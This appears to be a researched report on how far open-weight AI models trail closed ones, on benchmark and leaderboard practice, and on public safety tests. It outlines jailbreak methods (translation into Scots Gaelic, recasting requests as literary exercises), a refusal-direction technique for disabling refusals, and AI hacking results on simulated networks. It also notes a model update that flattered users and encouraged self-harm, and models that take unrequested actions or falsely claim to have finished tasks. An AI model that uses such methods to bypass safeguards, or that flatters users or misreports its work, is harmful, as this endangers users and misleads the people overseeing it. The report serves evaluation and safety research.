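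| Estimate | Published | Subject | How the evaluator measured the lag | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | General | Average from January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | General | Average from January 1 to May 28, 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five subjects | One open model, placed on a scale with earlier American models | About 8 months |
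| 17-benchmark analysis | 2026 | General | First closed and first open model to pass each score threshold | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | Release date of the open model minus that of a closed model with similar results | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Barry, Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | Hacking | Age, in October, of the closed models with similar scores | 6–7 months |
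| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Days since a closed model first reached the score | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |

Most of the apparent slip in open models between the July and October hacking estimates comes from the choice of end date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after GPT-5.5. Counting to mid-October instead gives a gap of six months. AISI measures the time between release dates, so its method would also have given about four months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

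Even with identical dates, one number would leave out a lot. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that treating the gap as a single "distance" obscures which capabilities the models cover. Epoch AI, for example, found open-weight models about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

### Why points do not convert simply into months

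Epoch AI's estimate from May 2026 is four months or eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to eleven points. Epoch AI has also estimated that the best score on its index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. At that speed, eight points would take nearly seven months:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Most of the difference between seven months and four comes from Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time (bootstrapping). If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up.

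Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up is generous. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, just under two points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. That gap could easily be noise, since the uncertainty range for Kimi alone runs from about 148 to 159. The rule probably counts Kimi as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, even though its score was lower. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

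Small differences in score can matter this much because the frontier rises in steps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 from January 1 until July 1, when a new one scores 157. On July 2 somebody releases an open model. If it scores 149.9, a closed model first reached its level on January 1, so it is six months behind. If it scores 150.1, no closed model reached its level until July 1, so it is one day behind. In both cases it trails the new closed model by about seven points. Epoch AI's tolerance prevents a fifth of a point from changing the answer by six months, but always in the open model's favor.

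The frontier also advances at varying speeds. Epoch AI likens the eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, more than the earlier trend predicted. If the frontier sped up to 20 points a year, an eight-point gap would equal less than five months.

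A new closed model affects the gap in points and the lag in time differently. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This put Kimi 31 points behind the leader on the Progress Index, but its lag kept rising by one day per day, because Fable 5.1 had been the first to reach Kimi's score. The lag measures how long an ability takes to become public. The gap in points better indicates how much more the best closed model can do, although nobody has shown that a point represents the same amount of practical ability all the way up the scale.

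### AISI's hacking tests

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two open-weight models that were candidates for the best at hacking when they came out. It used two kinds of test because a model may be good at individual techniques but unable to carry out a long attack.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking a cipher or working out what a piece of compiled software does. AISI chose them from a suite of 96 because they allowed comparison with older models' results. It grades tasks by the experience a person would need. Of the 70, 18 are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Open models matched the same closed models when AISI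 ran the full suite with 50 million tokens per task.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models from four months earlier. The comparison at the top level is rough because there were only eight expert tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

For the long attack, AISI built a simulated company network with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. A model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model generally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a little under seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at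 the frontier of hacking ability even at release.

AISI used this method to estimate a lag of four to seven months. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the narrow tasks and just under seven months behind on the network. In unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. It gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has far fewer of them and because, when a model stalls, it is hard to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge to break into the next machine or has lost track of a long plan.

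The open models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Model | One full run on the network | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months apart | Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| | GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Five months apart | Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

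An attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run of Opus 4.5. Repeated runs would help most on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds, and much less where it always gets stuck at the same step. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so its bills may have been different.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not look for the prompts, tools or settings that would bring out their best performance. If so, the true lag is somewhat shorter. The networks also had no staff defending them, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results are a poor guide to attacks on a well-protected company. This applied to open and closed models alike, so it matters less for the lag.

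CAISI similarly concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when Zhipu released it, but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

AISI had warned that it could not predict from its July results whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. By the end of the year, one open model had reached at least that level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi launched four months after Mythos 5, and its weights came out a month later. AISI says that the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held" since July.

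### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, twice the average lag Epoch AI gave for the same spring. CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method used to analyze exams.

Suppose two students sit different exams and both score 70%. Their marks are hard to compare, because one exam may have been harder. But if enough other students have answered questions from both exams, a statistician can estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In the simple version it chose, the probability that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is:

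p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has even odds of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has odds of about 3 to 1, a 75% chance. GPT-5.5 would succeed on the same task about 93% of the time.

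To express this as a time lag, CAISI identified an earlier American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, not open models with closed ones, but this makes little difference here because the leading American models were all closed.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on CAISI's nine benchmarks fit that assumption badly.

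| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
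| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and lost badly on three: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Interconnects argues that these three explain its low overall score and that each is open to question. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking benchmark, on the model and extrapolated the rest. PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, is CAISI's private test. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

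The weighting makes the objection more serious. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally and split each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. The only hacking test and the only abstract reasoning test therefore count for a fifth each, and PortBench for a tenth. Going by the nine benchmarks in the table, the three disputed tests carry half the total weight.

CAISI's change of method on ARC-AGI-2 probably lowered every model's score by a similar amount, since it scored all the models in the same way and its figures for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about six points below the official ones. Because PortBench is secret, outsiders cannot check it, but DeepSeek also cannot have trained on it. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It ran DeepSeek's model on rented hardware with the developer's recommended settings,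 and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA score.

The extrapolated hacking score is harder to defend. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on tasks it never attempted by assuming a single underlying ability, an assumption that the rest of the table gives reason to doubt. AISI's tests also found the model behind at hacking, by five months on narrow tasks and more than seven on the simulated network, but they don't clearly support a gap of eight months.

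DeepSeek's own figures suggest a smaller gap than CAISI's estimate of eight months. According to CAISI, V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. DeepSeek itself estimated a larger gap, of about three to six months behind the frontier, in its technical paper, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Estimates for this model therefore range from two to eight months, depending mainly on who chose the tests. Eight months fairly describes its performance on CAISI's mix of subjects, but the figure could change considerably if CAISI gave mathematics more weight and abstract reasoning less.

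### Is the gap closing?

The 17-benchmark analysis measures the gap on each benchmark separately instead of combining them into one index. For most benchmarks, it sets a threshold at every five percentage points, such as 50%, 55% and 60%, and records the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. This produced about 110 measured gaps. Open models lagged by eight to ten months on the eight private benchmarks, whose questions are not publicly available, and by four to six months on the nine public ones. The most likely reason is that developers of open models train more heavily towards public tests.

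Some of that difference may be an artefact, because two problems would make open models look further behind on private tests than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Closed developers have also had some access to two of the supposedly private sets. Separately, some benchmarks leave out important models, so the analysts had to judge which gaps to trust. They let an AI model make most of those decisions and overruled some of them.

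The analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both private and public tests. CAISI's chart also shows the Chinese models falling further behind over time. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, but this is weak evidence of a growing gap because one figure is an average over nearly three years and the other over five months.

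SemiAnalysis reached the opposite conclusion in August 2026. It divides the history of language models into eras, gives each era its own benchmarks, and measures how long an open model took to match an early closed leader. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agent era, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis says the lag has halved with each era, but a fall from 8.5 months to six is less than a third.

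The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. For reasoning models, SemiAnalysis measures from o1 in September 2024 to an updated version of R1 in May 2025, because the original R1 fell 12 points short on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks. Raschka, using the Progress Index, counts the original R1 as matching o1 after 130 days, about half that time.

Both trends could be real, because SemiAnalysis measures the time to match a fixed target, while most of the other estimates follow a moving frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. Open developers might match the first good agent in less time than they took to match the first reasoning model, even as the closed laboratories moved further ahead.

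These results are not enough to conclude confidently that the gap in general ability is closing. The evidence on hacking is better because AISI used similar tests throughout. The lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026 and has since stayed about the same.

### Closed models that outsiders cannot use

Every estimate in the table measures the lag from the date when evaluators could test a closed model, or when its developer released or announced it. The developer had the model before then. Epoch AI says its figures may be too low partly because the leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models. Raschka makes the same point about models that companies use privately.

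Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the starting date can matter. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, who used it to find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. The match may not be exact, since Epoch AI's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. A comparison of only publicly available models would leave out Mythos Preview.

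The public got access to Anthropic's new generation of models on June 9, with Claude Fable 5. SemiAnalysis assumes that Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days earlier. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, which matched Fable 5 on the Progress Index, 175 days behind, counting from Fable 5's release. If Anthropic already had a model that good in mid-February, Ergo was 289 days behind it, or more than nine months.

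Open developers also finish their models some time before releasing them, so the full correction has two parts:

lag in development = measured lag + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

If Amazon had held Ergo back for 30 days, for example, the development lag would be 175 + 114 − 30 = 259 days. If both companies had waited equally long, the correction would be zero. Closed developers probably wait longer generally, partly because they spend more time on safety testing, so most published lags are likely to understate the gap between the laboratories. Release dates are the right ones to use for someone who only wants to know what is available to the public.

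These delays can also create false trends in the measured lag. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. If closed developers cut such a delay to 114 days, the measured lag would grow by 104 days even though open developers were working as fast as before. If closed developers held models back longer, open models would appear to catch up. Outsiders usually can't correct for this because they rarely know when a model finished training. Even SemiAnalysis had to assume a date for Mythos.

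## How did evaluation practice spread beyond the large laboratories?

Comparing an open model with a closed one requires giving both the same test in the same way. Researchers were sharing tests long before chatbots existed. In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started TREC, a yearly contest in which teams searched the same documents for the same topics and the institute's assessors judged the results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counts TREC among the forerunners of today's AI benchmarks.

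### From ImageNet to MMLU

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton published in 2009, did most to make shared tests central to machine learning. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and kept the test answers secret. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto failed to name the right category in five guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Because the organisers had scored both teams on the same photographs, nobody could attribute the difference to an easier test, and many rivals soon switched to neural networks.

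The organisers allowed each team two test submissions a week, because a team that submits many slightly different versions will eventually get a good score by luck. In 2015 they barred Baidu for a year after its researchers used several accounts to submit about 200 times.

GLUE brought the same arrangement to language in 2018. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind combined nine English tasks into one average score and kept most of the test answers hidden on a server. Models passed the estimated human score on GLUE in about a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in January 2021.

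In 2020, researchers led by Dan Hendrycks at Berkeley released MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to college chemistry. The largest GPT-3 model got 44% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The team published the answers with the questions, so developers could test their own models without sending anything to an organiser. MMLU became one of a small set of standard tests, according to Ruder's *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*.

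Now that developers were evaluating their own models, they could also choose the method. Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's 86.4%. But Gemini Ultra had reasoned in writing before answering and used a rule to choose among its attempts, while GPT-4 had answered directly after seeing five examples. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) points out that Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% when it also answered directly, which put it below GPT-4.

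### Software for running the tests

Open software let people outside the large laboratories test many models the same way. EleutherAI, the volunteer collective that built the Pile, released the first version of its Language Model Evaluation Harness in 2021. The harness collects many benchmarks in one program, so a student can run any of them on a downloaded model with a single command.

Stanford University followed in 2022 with HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). Its researchers ran the tests themselves on 30 models and published the prompts and responses. Before HELM, developers had tested each model on an average of only 18% of HELM's core tasks, and some well-known models had no test in common.

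AISI published its own harness, Inspect, in May 2024, so individuals as well as governments can use it. Inspect can run agents by giving a model tools and an isolated computer to use them on. CAISI used it to run a science benchmark and to rebuild a hacking test from Carnegie Mellon University, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

### One question in a harness

A harness first loads an item, such as the MMLU question in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. Option A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", is correct, and option C is "via hexokinase". The harness then turns the item into a prompt by putting five solved questions before it, to show the model the format, and adding the word "Answer:" at the end.

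The model returns a probability for every token that could come next. For example, it might give 30% to A, 10% to B, 15% to C, 5% to D and 40% to the word "It". The harness needs a rule for turning these probabilities into an answer, and in 2023 the three main MMLU programs each used a different rule.

| Program | Rule | Answer in this example | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Berkeley code | Take the likeliest of the four letters | A | 1 |
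| HELM | Take the likeliest token of all | "It" | 0 |
| EleutherAI's harness, early 2023 | Take the likeliest full answer, letter and text together | C | 0 |

In the last row, the probability of a full answer is the probability of its letter multiplied by the probability of the text that follows. If the model gives the wording of option A a probability of 0.001 after writing "A", the full answer has a probability of 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003. If the wording of option C, which is shorter, has a probability of 0.01, its full answer has a probability of 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015 and wins, although A was the most probable letter.

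The harness records the mark, repeats the process for about 14,000 questions, averages the marks and saves a log. In an agent test, each item is a loop in which the model proposes a command and the harness runs it and returns the output, until the model finishes or reaches a limit. The scorer then checks what the model achieved, for example whether it found a string hidden on the machine.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

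In 2023 a team at Hugging Face tried to compare several published models and found it almost impossible. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* recounts that developers had reported scores without the code to reproduce them, and often with prompts chosen to show their model at its best. The company opened the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran every submitted model through one fixed version of EleutherAI's harness on the same type of machine. *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* gives the command for running the evaluation, so anyone with the hardware could check a result.

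Users soon noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower on MMLU on the leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face ran the same models through all three programs.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

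LLaMA-65B's score varied by 15 points across three implementations of the same test, even though the weights and questions were identical. Falcon-40B, a model from Abu Dhabi, scored higher than LLaMA-65B on EleutherAI's harness and lower on the other two implementations. Adding a constant to every score would not have fixed the discrepancy, because the harness lowered the strongest model's result and raised the weakest model's by seven points. EleutherAI's contributors rewrote their version to match the original, and Hugging Face retested its models.

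Even a fixed harness can score models unfairly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the leaderboard's harness treated a colon as the end of an answer, so it cut off models that gave long explanations, and some capable models scored zero. In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions because the leaderboard had rejected some correct answers on another test, MATH-Hard, over their formatting. The average MATH-Hard score rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*.

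Benchmark scores can still depend on the prompt. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026, it used a prompt that the developer, Zhipu, recommends for mathematics. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower.

Hugging Face replaced all the leaderboard's tests in June 2024, mainly because models were scoring close to the maximum on several of them and had probably trained on some. In March 2025 it closed the leaderboard, which had evaluated over 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. Announcing the closure on the company's site, burtenshaw argued that specialised community leaderboards would be more sustainable than relying on a single company to test everything. Limited computing capacity probably mattered too. The leaderboard ran on spare capacity in Hugging Face's cluster, and the company had already asked users to vote on which models to test first. One amateur developer replied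 to the announcement that people like him no longer had anywhere to compare their models with the professionals'.

Since February 2026 Hugging Face has collected scores instead of producing them. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a system in which the owner of a test dataset publishes instructions for running the test, in a format based on Inspect. Anyone can then submit a result for any model. The site keeps a history of every change, but a model's developer can hide results, so an unflattering score may not stay visible.

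### Public safety benchmarks

Safety tests followed a similar path a few years later. In 2020, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released RealToxicityPrompts, which gives a model the beginning of a sentence and measures how often it continues with something abusive. Once companies had trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests, researchers began publishing jailbreaks, prompts that get around refusals. Each team used its own list of requests and way of judging success, so readers could not tell which attack was strongest.

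The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, and several universities released HarmBench in February 2024. The benchmark contains 510 harmful behaviours, and they used it to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. They also released the model that judged the responses, so later researchers could score responses in the same way.

StrongREJECT, also from February 2024, dealt with a weakness in the marking. Researchers at Berkeley had tried to repeat a published attack that claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 did answer, but its instructions were vague and useless. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden requests and gives each response a score:

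score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

The "refused" rating is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings range from 0 to 1. A model that agrees to help but writes nonsense scores close to zero. The researchers found that many jailbreaks that defeat refusals also make the model less competent. For the same reason, CAISI now measures how much relevant detail a response contains.

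The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI led a group of academics and consultants who released the WMDP benchmark in March 2024. It tests models for hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions, most of them on biology and cybersecurity. The group left out the most dangerous information and asked about related knowledge instead, so a high score is indirect evidence that a model could help with a weapon. The group also wanted a way to check whether researchers could remove such knowledge from a model.

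Developers and academics run these three without an official examiner, often through Inspect or EleutherAI's harness, and report their own results. In December 2024, MLCommons, an industry consortium known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, launched AILuminate, which returned to an arrangement like ImageNet's. MLCommons wrote about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm, gave developers half for practice and kept the other half for official tests, which it runs itself. It grades each system from "poor" to "excellent" by comparing it with reference models.

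Later benchmarks have mostly made the requests harder to recognise or the tasks more realistic. MLCommons added a jailbreak test in October 2025. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) recast AILuminate's requests as exercises in literary or philosophical interpretation. Models that had refused nearly all the plain versions complied far more often with the recast ones. The researchers, at the Italian company DEXAI and Sapienza University of Rome, used three open-weight models as judges and took the majority verdict. Anyone can download the same judges and repeat the marking, which would be impossible if the judge were a closed model that its owner later updated.

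In biology, the non-profit SecureBio and its partners released the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025, with 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. They share the questions only with people they approve. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 got 44%. For hacking, Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model has to build a working attack, with partial credit for 16 kinds of progress, whereas WMDP tested only what a model knew about hacking.

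### What outsiders can do with open weights

Someone who downloads a model can control its exact input, which makes results easier to reproduce. Mai and Liang's retest of 25 models on MMLU, with one standard prompt wherever possible, gives a rough idea of the benefit. For 16 of the 17 open-weight models, the new score was within two percentage points of the developer's. All eight closed models scored lower than their developers had reported, by an average of three points.

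This doesn't show that closed developers exaggerated their scores. Anthropic's service rejected the standard prompt for Claude 2, and Claude 3 answered in full sentences until the testers told it to give only a letter. The testers could not use the original MMLU scoring rule because some services do not provide token probabilities. Google and OpenAI had also run some of their published tests on internal model versions that outsiders could not use.

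CAISI checked its set-up for GLM-5.2 as it had for DeepSeek V4 Pro, by reproducing the developer's own scores, this time on two benchmarks.

Open weights also let researchers study what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In 2024 researchers recorded these in 13 open chat models and subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. This gave a single direction in each model that largely controlled refusal. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse innocent requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones. The experiment wouldn't have been possible through a paid service that returns only text. It also gave people an easy way to disable refusals. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026),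 DeepSeek-R1 let researchers do this sort of work on a model close to the frontier.

A downloaded model also stays the same. Companies update the models behind their services, so the same question may get a different score a month later, as Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* notes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. The withdrawal protected the public, but outside researchers can no longer examine the faulty version, whereas they can still rerun the 2023 tests on LLaMA-65B. Casper and colleagues treat the permanence of downloaded models as a hazard, since OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss in the same way, but it is very useful to scientists who want to check old results.

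### Money, experts and secrets

Testing a model costs money even when its weights and the testing software are free. Most university departments don't have the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3. Long agent tests are also expensive. At list prices, ten runs of AISI's simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $850.

Expert graders are harder to find than GPUs. Evaluators can use a language model to identify refusals at low cost, but they need a specialist to judge whether a laboratory protocol would work. Even CAISI's biology safeguard test records only whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct.

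A university cannot write a proper test of nuclear weapons design because its staff cannot lawfully see the classified answers. Anthropic went to the US National Nuclear Security Administration to have Claude tested on the subject.

Government testers also get better access to closed models. CAISI measured the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on versions with the system-level safeguards turned off. An academic who pays for the public service may be unable to tell whether a failure was due to the model's lack of skill or to a filter. This problem doesn't arise with a downloaded model.

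### Chatbot Arena and its critics

Chatbot Arena, which Berkeley researchers started in 2023, avoids the cost of expert graders by asking the public. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. If models A and B have scores a and b, the chance that A wins is:

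P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A chatbot with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Because visitors keep asking new questions, developers cannot simply train their models on the answers in advance, and the site's ranking of chatbots became the most widely quoted.

Singh and colleagues examined data from two million of the Arena's contests, covering 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. No academic laboratory tested any. The Arena's organisers allowed this, unlike ImageNet's when Baidu did something similar.

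The researchers also tried it themselves. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reported that Google and OpenAI models had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The organisers had quietly stopped showing 205 models to voters, most of them open, but listed only 47 as retired. In one experiment, a model trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a related test, while a version trained without Arena data won 23.5%. The added data improved performance little on other tasks.

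The researchers acknowledge that eight of the 13 worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the Arena's operators disputed much of the analysis. They said that their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test privately, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. They also objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so its results reveal little about human votes. Singh and colleagues had anticipated that objection by citing a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but a correlation across existing models does not guarantee that training for one test helps equally on the other.

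The two sides' figures for open models are easier to reconcile. LMArena complained that the researchers put open models' share of the data at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to about 39%.

The main disagreement is about how much private testing raises a score. LMArena estimates about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says the advantage fades as new votes arrive. That estimate is plausible if the gain comes only from luck. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score roughly 14 points too high. The researchers' simulation produced much larger gains because its versions differed in quality, but, as LMArena says, the researchers chose the size of those differences.

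New votes will not remove an advantage that comes from picking the version voters like best. LMArena sees no harm in this, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but Llama 4 is a strong counterexample. Meta entered a version tuned to please voters, and it reached second place. When LMArena added the version that people could download, it came 32nd. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and promised to tighten its rules.

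LMArena also agreed to mark retired models and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on private versions and a requirement to publish the scores of all of them, but LMArena did not accept either in its reply.

The site's paid evaluation service reached annualised revenue of $100 million in June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October investors valued the company, now called Arena, at $3.1 billion, and it added a safety ranking, as IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports. The ranking measures whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. When LMArena became a company, it promised to stay neutral, but it now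 sells analysis to some of the developers it ranks.

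## Who tests open models for safety, and what do the tests find?

When Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published scores for coding, science and mathematics, but none for hacking ability, resistance to attackers who try to take over an agent, or refusal of harmful requests. CAISI noted these gaps and ran its own tests in all three areas. Much of the safety evidence on leading open models comes from outsiders such as government institutes, rival developers and companies that sell testing.

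### What developers publish

Developers usually describe a model's abilities and limits in a model card, a document that accompanies the weights, but these cards vary widely in how much they cover. In its card for gpt-oss, from August 2025, OpenAI gave results for refusals, jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, and warned that companies might need to add their own protections to match those in OpenAI's services. Meta ran human trials for Llama 3.1 in 2024, in which people attempted hacking challenges and planned chemical or biological attacks with and without the model's help. Meta reported no significant difference. DeepSeek said little about safety when it released R1 in January 2025, but added an evaluation when the journal Nature published its paper that September. The French company Mistral said in the card for its first chat model, in 2023, that the model had no moderation mechanisms.

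Zhipu released *GLM-5.3* in August 2026 and included hacking results in the model card. It claims that the model has the best score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find software flaws, and that it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting them. Zhipu says this ability developed faster than it had expected. The scores help show how dangerous the model could be, but they don't measure how often it would refuse to help a criminal.

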